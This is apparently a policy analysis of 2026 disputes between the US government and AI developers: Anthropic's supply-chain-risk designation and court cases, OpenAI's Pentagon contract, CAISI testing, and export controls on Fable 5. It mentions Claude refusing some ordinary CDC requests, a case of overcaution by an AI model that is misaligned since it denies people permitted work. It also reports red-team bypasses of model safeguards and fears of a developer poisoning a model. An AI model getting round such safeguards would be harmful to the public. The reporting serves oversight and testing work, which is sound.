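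The California court suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. It held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary. The department had also broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with the company. The court found no sign in the record that officials had considered milder measures. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order every military supplier to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

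The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic might instead "poison" a future version before delivering it.

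The court also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The argument was partly about the government's role, because courts give it more latitude to respond to speech as an employer or customer than when it uses its sovereign power. At a hearing that Lawfare covered, a government lawyer said it had acted as a contracting party. The court disagreed because the orders went well beyond ending a contract and restricted whom other companies could deal with.

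The D.C. Circuit was more favorable to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchases during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The size of that harm was uncertain. Anthropic told the California court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but the April order cites Amodei's public statement that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers (order published by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

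On September 25 the panel upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever that person's motive. They accepted that Anthropic has no kill switch, but pointed out that it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use old versions forever. They also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

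Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" means deliberate, deceptive subversion, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage." In her view, Congress did not intend the law to apply to a contractor that openly and honestly enforces its restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

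The rulings conflict over the government's reasons for excluding Anthropic, but not over section 3252, since the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under that section's narrower definition. In California, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If that was the real fear, Anthropic could not have removed it by accepting "all lawful uses." But the Washington majority rejected the retaliation claim on the ground that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing that term.

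Because the second designation survived, Michael could say on September 3, a week after the California ruling, that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive.

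### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the February 27 designation. It published the main clauses the next day and added to them on March 2, after a user boycott and an open letter in which hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic's position. Sam Altman admitted that the company had rushed the deal. The table compares the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) with Anthropic's position as the California court described it.

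| Subject | OpenAI's published terms | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| General use | All lawful purposes | Most uses, with two exceptions |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| Surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No mass surveillance of Americans |
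| Other high-stakes decisions | None that require a human's approval under the same authorities | Not among its two restrictions |
| Domestic law enforcement | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws permit | Not among its two restrictions |
| Intelligence agencies | The NSA and other agencies in the department need a new agreement | Allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence |
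| Enforcement | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its staff stay involved | Contract terms only |

OpenAI said its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. Its deal does provide stronger enforcement, because OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", the software that monitors requests and can block them. Anthropic had firm rules but no way to enforce them once the department had installed the model. OpenAI's written limits are weaker, though, because most of them forbid only what some other law or policy already forbids. For example, the weapons clause requires human control of a particular weapon only where department policy does.

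OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board, while its agreement allows only cloud use. This makes sense for a weapon that has to work without a connection, but it is less reassuring for one that can reach a data center.

### Who decides what is lawful

Suppose the department wants to use a model to search a large set of purchased location data. Its lawyers conclude that this is legal, but OpenAI's lawyers disagree. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the department acts on its own interpretation, and the company can contest it only afterward. Tillipman regards this as the main difference between the two developers' approaches. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits that refer to legal authorities the government interprets.

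OpenAI says the agreement refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today," so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere refer only to "applicable law" and "Department policy." Even if the full agreement freezes the rules, the department could still reinterpret existing laws.

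Under the March 2 addition, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. An analyst might ask a model to map the contacts of a foreign suspect and receive detailed profiles of a dozen Americans who had phoned him. The department could say it had complied because the analyst did not intend to monitor those Americans, even though it would hold the same information as if he had. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could make the prohibition ineffective unless the agreement defines surveillance to include foreseeable by-products of this kind or has a procedure for handling them. The addition also prohibits "deliberate" tracking with purchased data, which addresses an important loophole, but "deliberate" has the same weakness.

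OpenAI's safeguards might also block something that the Pentagon considers lawful. Something similar happened in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using Anthropic's commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. That case was easy to resolve because both sides wanted the agency's requests answered. If the Pentagon requested something that OpenAI wanted to refuse, the two sides could invoke conflicting terms. One clause permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI has "full discretion" over the safety stack, and the published text does not specify which prevails.

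Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect its request to be granted. Altman was not confident that OpenAI could resist, either. He told employees that they do not get to make operational decisions, and that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate a safety stack that "annoys them." He also assumed that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

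The September ruling makes OpenAI's position more awkward. Tillipman says the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk that a supplier might disable the model during an operation. The contract removes that risk on paper, but OpenAI runs the model on its own terms and can update the filters, which gives it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. If manipulating a product to deny its function is a supply-chain risk regardless of motive, OpenAI's safety stack appears to fit the definition at least as well as Anthropic's training of new versions did.

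### How well the contractor category fits

The contractor category assumes that the buyer can specify the product and switch suppliers. For a plane or a truck, it also assumes that the manufacturer has little influence after delivery.

The department can specify some things about a model, such as where it runs and how well it performs on a set of tasks, but nobody can list in advance how it should respond to every request. So before the department approves a new version of Claude, its staff and the cloud companies test the model on prompts that resemble real work, without supervision from Anthropic. This testing is a reasonable substitute for a specification, but the department has to repeat it for each version. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the court heard at the May hearing in Washington that AI would be "totally different"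 in three months.

Judge Katsas summarized the department's remaining worry at that hearing: "The model is unpredictable." The concern is fair but hardly specific to Anthropic. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so disqualifying suppliers for unpredictability would leave the Pentagon with no frontier model to buy.

Where the model runs determines whether the supplier can alter it after delivery. A version of Claude on the department's systems is fixed, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. OpenAI can adjust its safeguards at any time because it runs them itself. OpenAI's arrangement better protects the developer's limits but gives the buyer less control, so a contract cannot fully satisfy both parties.

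A government with several potential suppliers for its next contract may still depend on its current one for operations already under way, because switching takes time. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI's quick signature supported his claim. But the department gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tillipman, officials were so worried about losing Claude suddenly that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. By April, White House officials were also discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model.

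### The case for the government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The best evidence for this is an offer Anthropic seems to have meant as a concession. According to Michael, its leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander under attack should not have to wait for an executive to answer the phone, and the public expects elected officials and the officers under them, not an executive, to make that decision. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions, but this one makes the objection serious.

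The government could not substantiate its claim that a developer could use a kill switch to disable a model during an operation. It has a stronger reason to worry that a supplier might end its agreement, withhold the next version or add restrictions, because a military that plans its operations around a model needs to know that it will still have a good one next year. Sharon Swingle, a government lawyer, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines."

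These are strong reasons to refuse Anthropic's terms but weaker reasons for the designation. The department was free to refuse, and Amodei had offered several times to help it move to another supplier. The department's best argument is that refusing to buy Claude would not have removed it from other contractors' products, and the majority in Washington accepted that a "clean break" was quicker than examining each use. The California court said that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that ordinary exclusion rules already cover many subcontracts. However, those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which may include much of what Anthropic sells.

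Unless the full court reverses the panel, the Pentagon can designate a domestic supplier a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law without showing hostile intent. A contractor that refuses a contract term normally risks losing the sale, but a developer that refuses one now also risks losing its business with other defense companies.

### Contracts in place of public law

Tillipman calls the current arrangement "regulation by contract" and concludes that procurement cannot substitute for public law. Contract terms bind only the companies that sign them, and the parties can change them without a vote or a hearing. OpenAI's March 2 amendment, for example, added a limit on domestic surveillance, which Altman announced in a post on X in response to angry users and employees. The limit may well be an improvement, but OpenAI and the Pentagon could remove it with another amendment.

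There are two objections to this conclusion. First, public law, including the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes, binds the military whatever its contracts say, as Tillipman acknowledges. Second, a statute would not end arguments over interpretation, since officials would usually be the first to interpret it too. Some of the weaknesses of "any lawful use" come from the laws it refers to.

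Neither objection makes contracts a good way to set policy. A statute covers every supplier, and Congress can demand reports on how officials apply it. A contract restriction protects the public only until the government finds a developer willing to omit it, which took a few hours in February. Far more people know about the Pentagon's request because Anthropic refused it, but a company can only refuse to take part. Rules on whether the military may analyze purchased data about Americans, or let a machine choose a target, should apply to every model it uses, and only legislation on military AI could ensure that.

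### The disputed release under a contract

In the disputed-release case, a security agency fears that intruders will use a new model against hospitals and power companies. If the agency is only a customer, it has little power to stop the release. It can immediately refuse to buy the model, without revealing the messages it intercepted. It can also show the developer the demonstration that any skilled tester could repeat, and make a fix a condition of purchase. But the agency is worried about other customers, and a purchase contract does not normally govern sales to them.

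The agency could try to buy more influence in advance through an other transaction agreement. In exchange for payment, the developer could be required to delay any release for 30 days if the agency objected, and an arbitrator with a security clearance would examine the secret evidence. The agreement would settle who decides, how quickly, and who pays for a needless delay. It would bind only developers that signed it, and those with the most private funding would have the least reason to sign.

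If the developer refused, the department could threaten to designate it a supply-chain risk. The September ruling would allow the department to make the designation before hearing the company's objections, and an appeal might take more than six months, as Anthropic's did. The designation would keep the model out of military systems, but the developer could still sell to everyone else, so it would not make the hospitals safer.

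## Developers as voluntary partners in testing and security

The US government wanted to examine models before they went on sale, but Congress had given it no right to do so, so it asked developers for access. The leading developers agreed, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations. In June, the department used its control of exports to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Developers still cooperate, and officials still call the cooperation voluntary, but companies now know that refusing can lead to their models being taken off the market.

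### A voluntary test, step by step

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it examine models before public release, assess them again afterward, and do joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has renegotiated the two oldest agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

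The developer then supplies a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. These safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block parts of it, and training to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators test the model with safeguards to learn how hard they are to get past, and without them to learn how much help an intruder would get if the safeguards failed. The unprotected version is the one a hostile intelligence service would most like to steal, so it helps that the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

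CAISI's staff run the tests, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies, and specialists from across the government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced a total of more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. In the announcement, CAISI did not break down the total by developer or report how many tests led a company to change something.

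In one published example, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and built a demonstration attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which summarizes the company's own account. Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's better-funded counterpart, had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week since May 2025, using tools that OpenAI does not give the public.

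The developer decides how to respond to the findings. NIST calls the results "voluntary product improvements," and CAISI cannot order a fix or postpone a launch. OpenAI had good reason to close the two flaws and could do it in a day. A finding that required months of retraining, delivered just before a launch, would be a much stronger test of a company's willingness to cooperate.

### The executive order of June 2026

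Trump signed the order on early access on June 2, after pulling back an earlier version in late May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the signed order allows 30. In BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, calls this "a minor win" for the technology industry but adds that the industry still fears the voluntary system will become mandatory.

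Under the text published by the White House, a developer can start the process while a model is still in development by asking whether the NSA's director will count it as a covered frontier model. If so, the government then has access for 30 days, until the model goes to "trusted partners." The developer and officials may choose these partners together, so that those organizations can use the model to strengthen their defenses. The public may have to wait longer for access.

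The order creates no license, but a separate clause preserves each department's existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used that power against Anthropic ten days later.

Developers that take part get few guarantees. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the government has no deadline for responding. A company can also do little to contest the NSA's finding, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard for the finding.

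Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to work out the details with developers. They produced a framework, but the White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. Smaller developers, who were not part of the discussions, must therefore guess at the rules they may one day have to follow.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

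Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing. In that program, selected organizations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

Glasswing had started well as a partnership. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 American companies in April, then to about 40 more in consultation with security agencies. The administration later approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly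 cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The trigger came from Amazon, whose researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, obtained information that could help in a cyberattack, and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

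Anthropic had told the government about the launch date several times, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had not objected. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m.

### The legal basis

The "is informed" letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. Harvard Law Review identifies two legal provisions behind it. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. That regulation fits poorly with an order covering every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. The other is a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to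 national security.

It is harder to say whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the servers. The department has said in the past that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

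The government's strongest counterargument is that a rival can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review disputes the argument because the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground."

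The legal case was weak, but Anthropic complied by about 10 p.m. that Friday, after Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

### Anthropic's objection and the government's answer

Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that no one will ever bypass. It said that if one narrow weakness justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models. It did not dispute that government should be able to block dangerous releases, but it wanted that power to rest on a statute and a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

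An administration source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that none of this would have happened had the company moved to fix the weakness or pause access. The complaint is reasonable if the danger was real. Officials had tried persuasion first, and a pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic much less than what followed.

The published evidence on the danger favors Anthropic, although much of it comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's later tests, which supported its claim that other models, including weaker ones, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including one of its smallest. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked for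 the sort of help defenders need every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which he attributed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If that is a fair summary, the government had just forced a model offline whose protections its own testers thought highly of. CAISI may have revised its view after two weeks of closer study, or Lutnick may have had other evidence. Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licenses, did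 not have to sign off on the letter.

### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. The solution was mostly technical. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, which burdens ordinary programmers. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

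Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious weaknesses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It is also drafting a severity scale for safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that future disputes can start from an agreed measure. The scale has four criteria: how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first.

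The final paragraph of Lutnick's June 30 letter reserves the department's right to bring back the license requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments," according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic had worked with government testers voluntarily for nearly two years, but the department could now punish it for breaking its commitments.

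### The influence of cloud providers

Amazon has invested in Anthropic and is one of the companies that sell access to its models. GeekWire reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and plans to invest as much as $20 billion more. Asked about the calls, Amazon said that governments often seek a leading cloud provider's advice on security risks.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. They run the machines on which developers train and sell models, so they see problems early, and they can reach a cabinet secretary by phone. The Fable 5 case supports a more modest version of this claim, since Amazon passed on information but did not switch anything off, and officials made the decision.

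A report can still do a lot of damage if officials act on it within a day. Amazon had money to lose by reporting the weakness, which makes its warning more credible. But the next report could come from a cloud company that sells a competing model, as Google does, and would gain if officials overreacted. An investor might also keep quiet to protect its stake. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem voluntarily. A formal process could require the reporting company to declare its interests, and could give the developer time to respond before officials acted.

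### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (June 25, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

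OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear each customer first. Required clearance would have given officials a veto over OpenAI's customers, rather than just keeping them informed.

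OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default," because it keeps good tools from network defenders and others. It still went along because it thought this was the surest route to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 as below "Critical," the top level on its scale of hacking ability. The model found flaws in two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that such thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model, and gave that as a reason of its own for releasing in phases.

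CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the green light, and the public launch followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. The White House objected to the phrase "green light." An official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies."

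The official was legally right, since nobody had issued an order. But OpenAI had changed its launch at the government's request, two weeks after the Commerce Department took a competitor's models off the market. Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks but did not say which ones. Smillie (2026) quotes him in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* as supporting government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick."

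### The review of Astra

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the Critical level on the company's own measure of danger. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release to add safety testing once it suspected the model might reach that level, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). The administration also reviewed the model. In early September, Altman confirmed the review, called it a "productive process," and noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, first for a limited set of organizations and within days for paying customers. It kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted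 testers.

OpenAI was holding Astra back for its own reasons, so the launch date is weak evidence of how much time the government's review added. It is still puzzling that the government asked for limits on GPT-5.6, which was below the Critical level, but then let Astra, which had reached that level, go on general sale fairly smoothly. Astra's safeguards may have been much better, or both sides may have learned how to handle the process, as Altman had predicted in July. Anyone who could read the framework would be better able to judge.

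### The cryptography findings

The cooperation in December 2026 concerned discoveries that models had made, not the release of a model. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

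The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It uses different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. On December 2, the NSA had urged an immediate move, and Anthropic and OpenAI both brought their own transitions forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies also restricted access to the research.

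Early that month, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency disputes this, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The joint statement announces no pause. It argues for continuing because developers need to know what a model can do before they release it, finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

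If the NSA did make the request, it went further than anything the government had asked of OpenAI over GPT-5.6. It would have affected what the companies study, over which the government has very little formal power. The NSA's two jobs, protecting American networks and breaking into foreign ones, can also conflict here, because a secret weakness in a widely used cipher is both a danger and an opportunity for the agency. In December it chose protection and told everyone to upgrade.

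Public communication during the episode went less well. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. The two sides had kept the technical details secret but had not agreed early enough on what to tell everyone else.

### Whether the cooperation is voluntary

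A partnership assumes that the two sides share aims and that either can leave freely. Developers and security agencies do share aims. Neither wants criminals to use a new model against a hospital, and in the cryptography case both wanted the world to upgrade before anyone else found the same weaknesses. But they disagree about who should bear the losses when a release is delayed as a precaution. A developer loses sales and ground to its rivals with each week of delay, and the officials who ask for the delay bear none of these losses.

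It is much more doubtful that developers are free to leave. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward "voluntarily." Kessler replied that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that ignores the order's voluntary process, and that the industry now knows this. A person familiar with the Fable 5 episode told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had already shown that a company can lose far more than one contract over a disagreement.

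Developers that cooperate under the threat of export controls might have cooperated without it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first testing agreements in 2024, well before the threat, and they benefit from free testing by people who may know things about attackers that the companies do not. OpenAI also slowed Astra under its own rules. Testing would probably continue, at least at the largest developers, if the threat disappeared.

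Developers have been less willing to delay or withdraw models. OpenAI wrote that it did not want the GPT-5.6 process to last, and Anthropic refused to pull Fable 5 until it received a legal order. The clearest evidence that such requests are voluntary would be a developer that declined one, launched anyway and suffered no consequences, but Anthropic received the order the same afternoon it declined.

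Some developers also have better relations with officials than others. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, had accused Anthropic of fearmongering months before Fable 5. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick addressed the June 30 letter to another Anthropic executive rather than to Dario Amodei, whom the administration had attacked. A bank that its regulator dislikes can still show that it meets the capital rules. A developer in a voluntary scheme with unpublished rules must rely on its relationship with officials, which may be poor for reasons unrelated to the model.

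### The case for informal cooperation

Defenders of the current arrangement can point first to its speed. OpenAI fixed two flaws in a day. Anthropic and the government went from an outright ban to a tested fix in 18 days, while Congress spent the summer on bills that never reached the House floor. NIST says it drafted CAISI's agreements to accommodate rapid changes in the technology, and a statute is much harder to revise.

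The cryptography findings are the best argument for discretion. An agency that had to publish its evidence and invite comments would have shown hostile intelligence services where to look. Because the companies trusted the government enough to report the weaknesses early, the NSA could warn the public without revealing the methods. A company that expected to be fined or banned for reporting bad news might have waited longer to share it.

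Each side also has knowledge the other lacks, since developers know their own models and security agencies know who is attacking what. Because CAISI has a small budget, it depends on engineers and computing power that developers lend it. This help improves its tests but makes it less independent.

The case for voluntary partnership is strong for testing and for handling discoveries, where both sides mostly want the same thing and secrecy protects people, but it is weaker for decisions to hold back a model. The government could keep its evidence secret and still publish the deadline for its answer and the name of the official who can extend a delay, since neither would help anyone break encryption. It could also act quickly and still let the company appeal afterward. Several bills in Congress would replace the voluntary tests with mandatory ones, which would settle some of these questions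 but reduce flexibility.

### The disputed release between partners

In the disputed-release case, the security agency would tell the developer about its fears over the new model, perhaps through CAISI. The developer's engineers could repeat the demonstration almost at once and start on a fix. The intercepted messages would be harder to share. The agency could brief a few employees who hold security clearances, but they could not tell their colleagues what they had learned, so the chief executive might have to postpone a launch on their advice without knowing the reason.

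The executive order offers a useful compromise by letting trusted partners receive a model before the public does, and it mentions getting such tools to rural hospitals and local utilities. The hospitals and power companies in the example could use the model to look for their own weak points before intruders had it. Two weeks is not long for that, and a small hospital may have nobody who can install the fixes, so the developer would probably have to delay the launch anyway.

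Only the developer could make that decision. If it waits and the fear proves groundless, it bears the losses alone and has no one to appeal to, because the government has not officially decided anything. Going ahead would harm the hospitals and their patients if the agency was right.

If the developer refuses, the agency could ask the Commerce Department for an order like the one against Fable 5. That would end the partnership, at least for this model, and it might not protect the hospitals, because export controls apply to foreign users. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A developer that could verify nationality could keep selling the model in the United States, including to intruders who are American citizens.

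## Developers as regulated companies

A developer in a voluntary scheme has to guess what officials want and what they will do if it refuses. Under general rules, every developer can know both in advance. California and the European Union already have such rules for frontier AI, and members of Congress have drafted more. But governments mostly lack what they need to regulate frontier models, including an agreed measure of danger and inspectors who can apply it.

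### From coverage to appeal

A regulatory law identifies the companies it covers, sets a standard, and requires those companies to prove that they meet it. Inspectors check the proof, an authority penalizes violations, and companies can appeal. Banks, for example, need a license, must follow capital rules, undergo examinations, and can challenge penalties in court. Frontier AI makes each of these steps harder, beginning with coverage, because legislators disagree about whether a law should apply to models, their uses, or the companies that make them.

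The standard is the least settled part, because there is no measure of a model's danger comparable to a bank's capital ratio. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal oversight, would give government agencies six months to write a hazard scale modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. That deadline looks optimistic because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control over a model, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Even ordinary terms can take years to define. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

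Proof is difficult because the developer holds most of the evidence. A car-safety regulator can buy a car and crash it, but an AI regulator cannot buy a model that is still in training, so it has to rely on the developer for access and often for test results. A badly designed law can make this worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if strict rules applied only to models with known dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

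Inspectors usually concentrate on products that reach the public, but a developer can cause harm with a model it never sells. It might use the model to trade on financial markets, guard its own networks or develop the next model. A flaw in the model could then spread to other systems the developer builds. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes stationing independent examiners inside the companies, much as the Pentagon places staff in weapons manufacturers' factories. These examiners could see internal use as it happened, if the government could hire enough people with the expertise to understand it.

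Penalties have to be severe enough to influence companies with very large revenues. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, which is less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An order to stop selling a model would hurt a developer far more, so the right to appeal is more important. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, it gave Anthropic no hearing and published no reasons.

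Finally, the government would be regulating frontier AI developers that it also buys from. Officials might be lenient with a developer whose model the military depends on, or use safety rules to punish one that refused a contract. Congress gave the governors of the Federal Reserve, which supervises many large banks, 14-year terms to make them less dependent on the president. The main bills before Congress in December 2026 would instead place the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the order against Fable 5.

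### Rules for models, uses and companies

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, is the best-known attempt to regulate models. It would have covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

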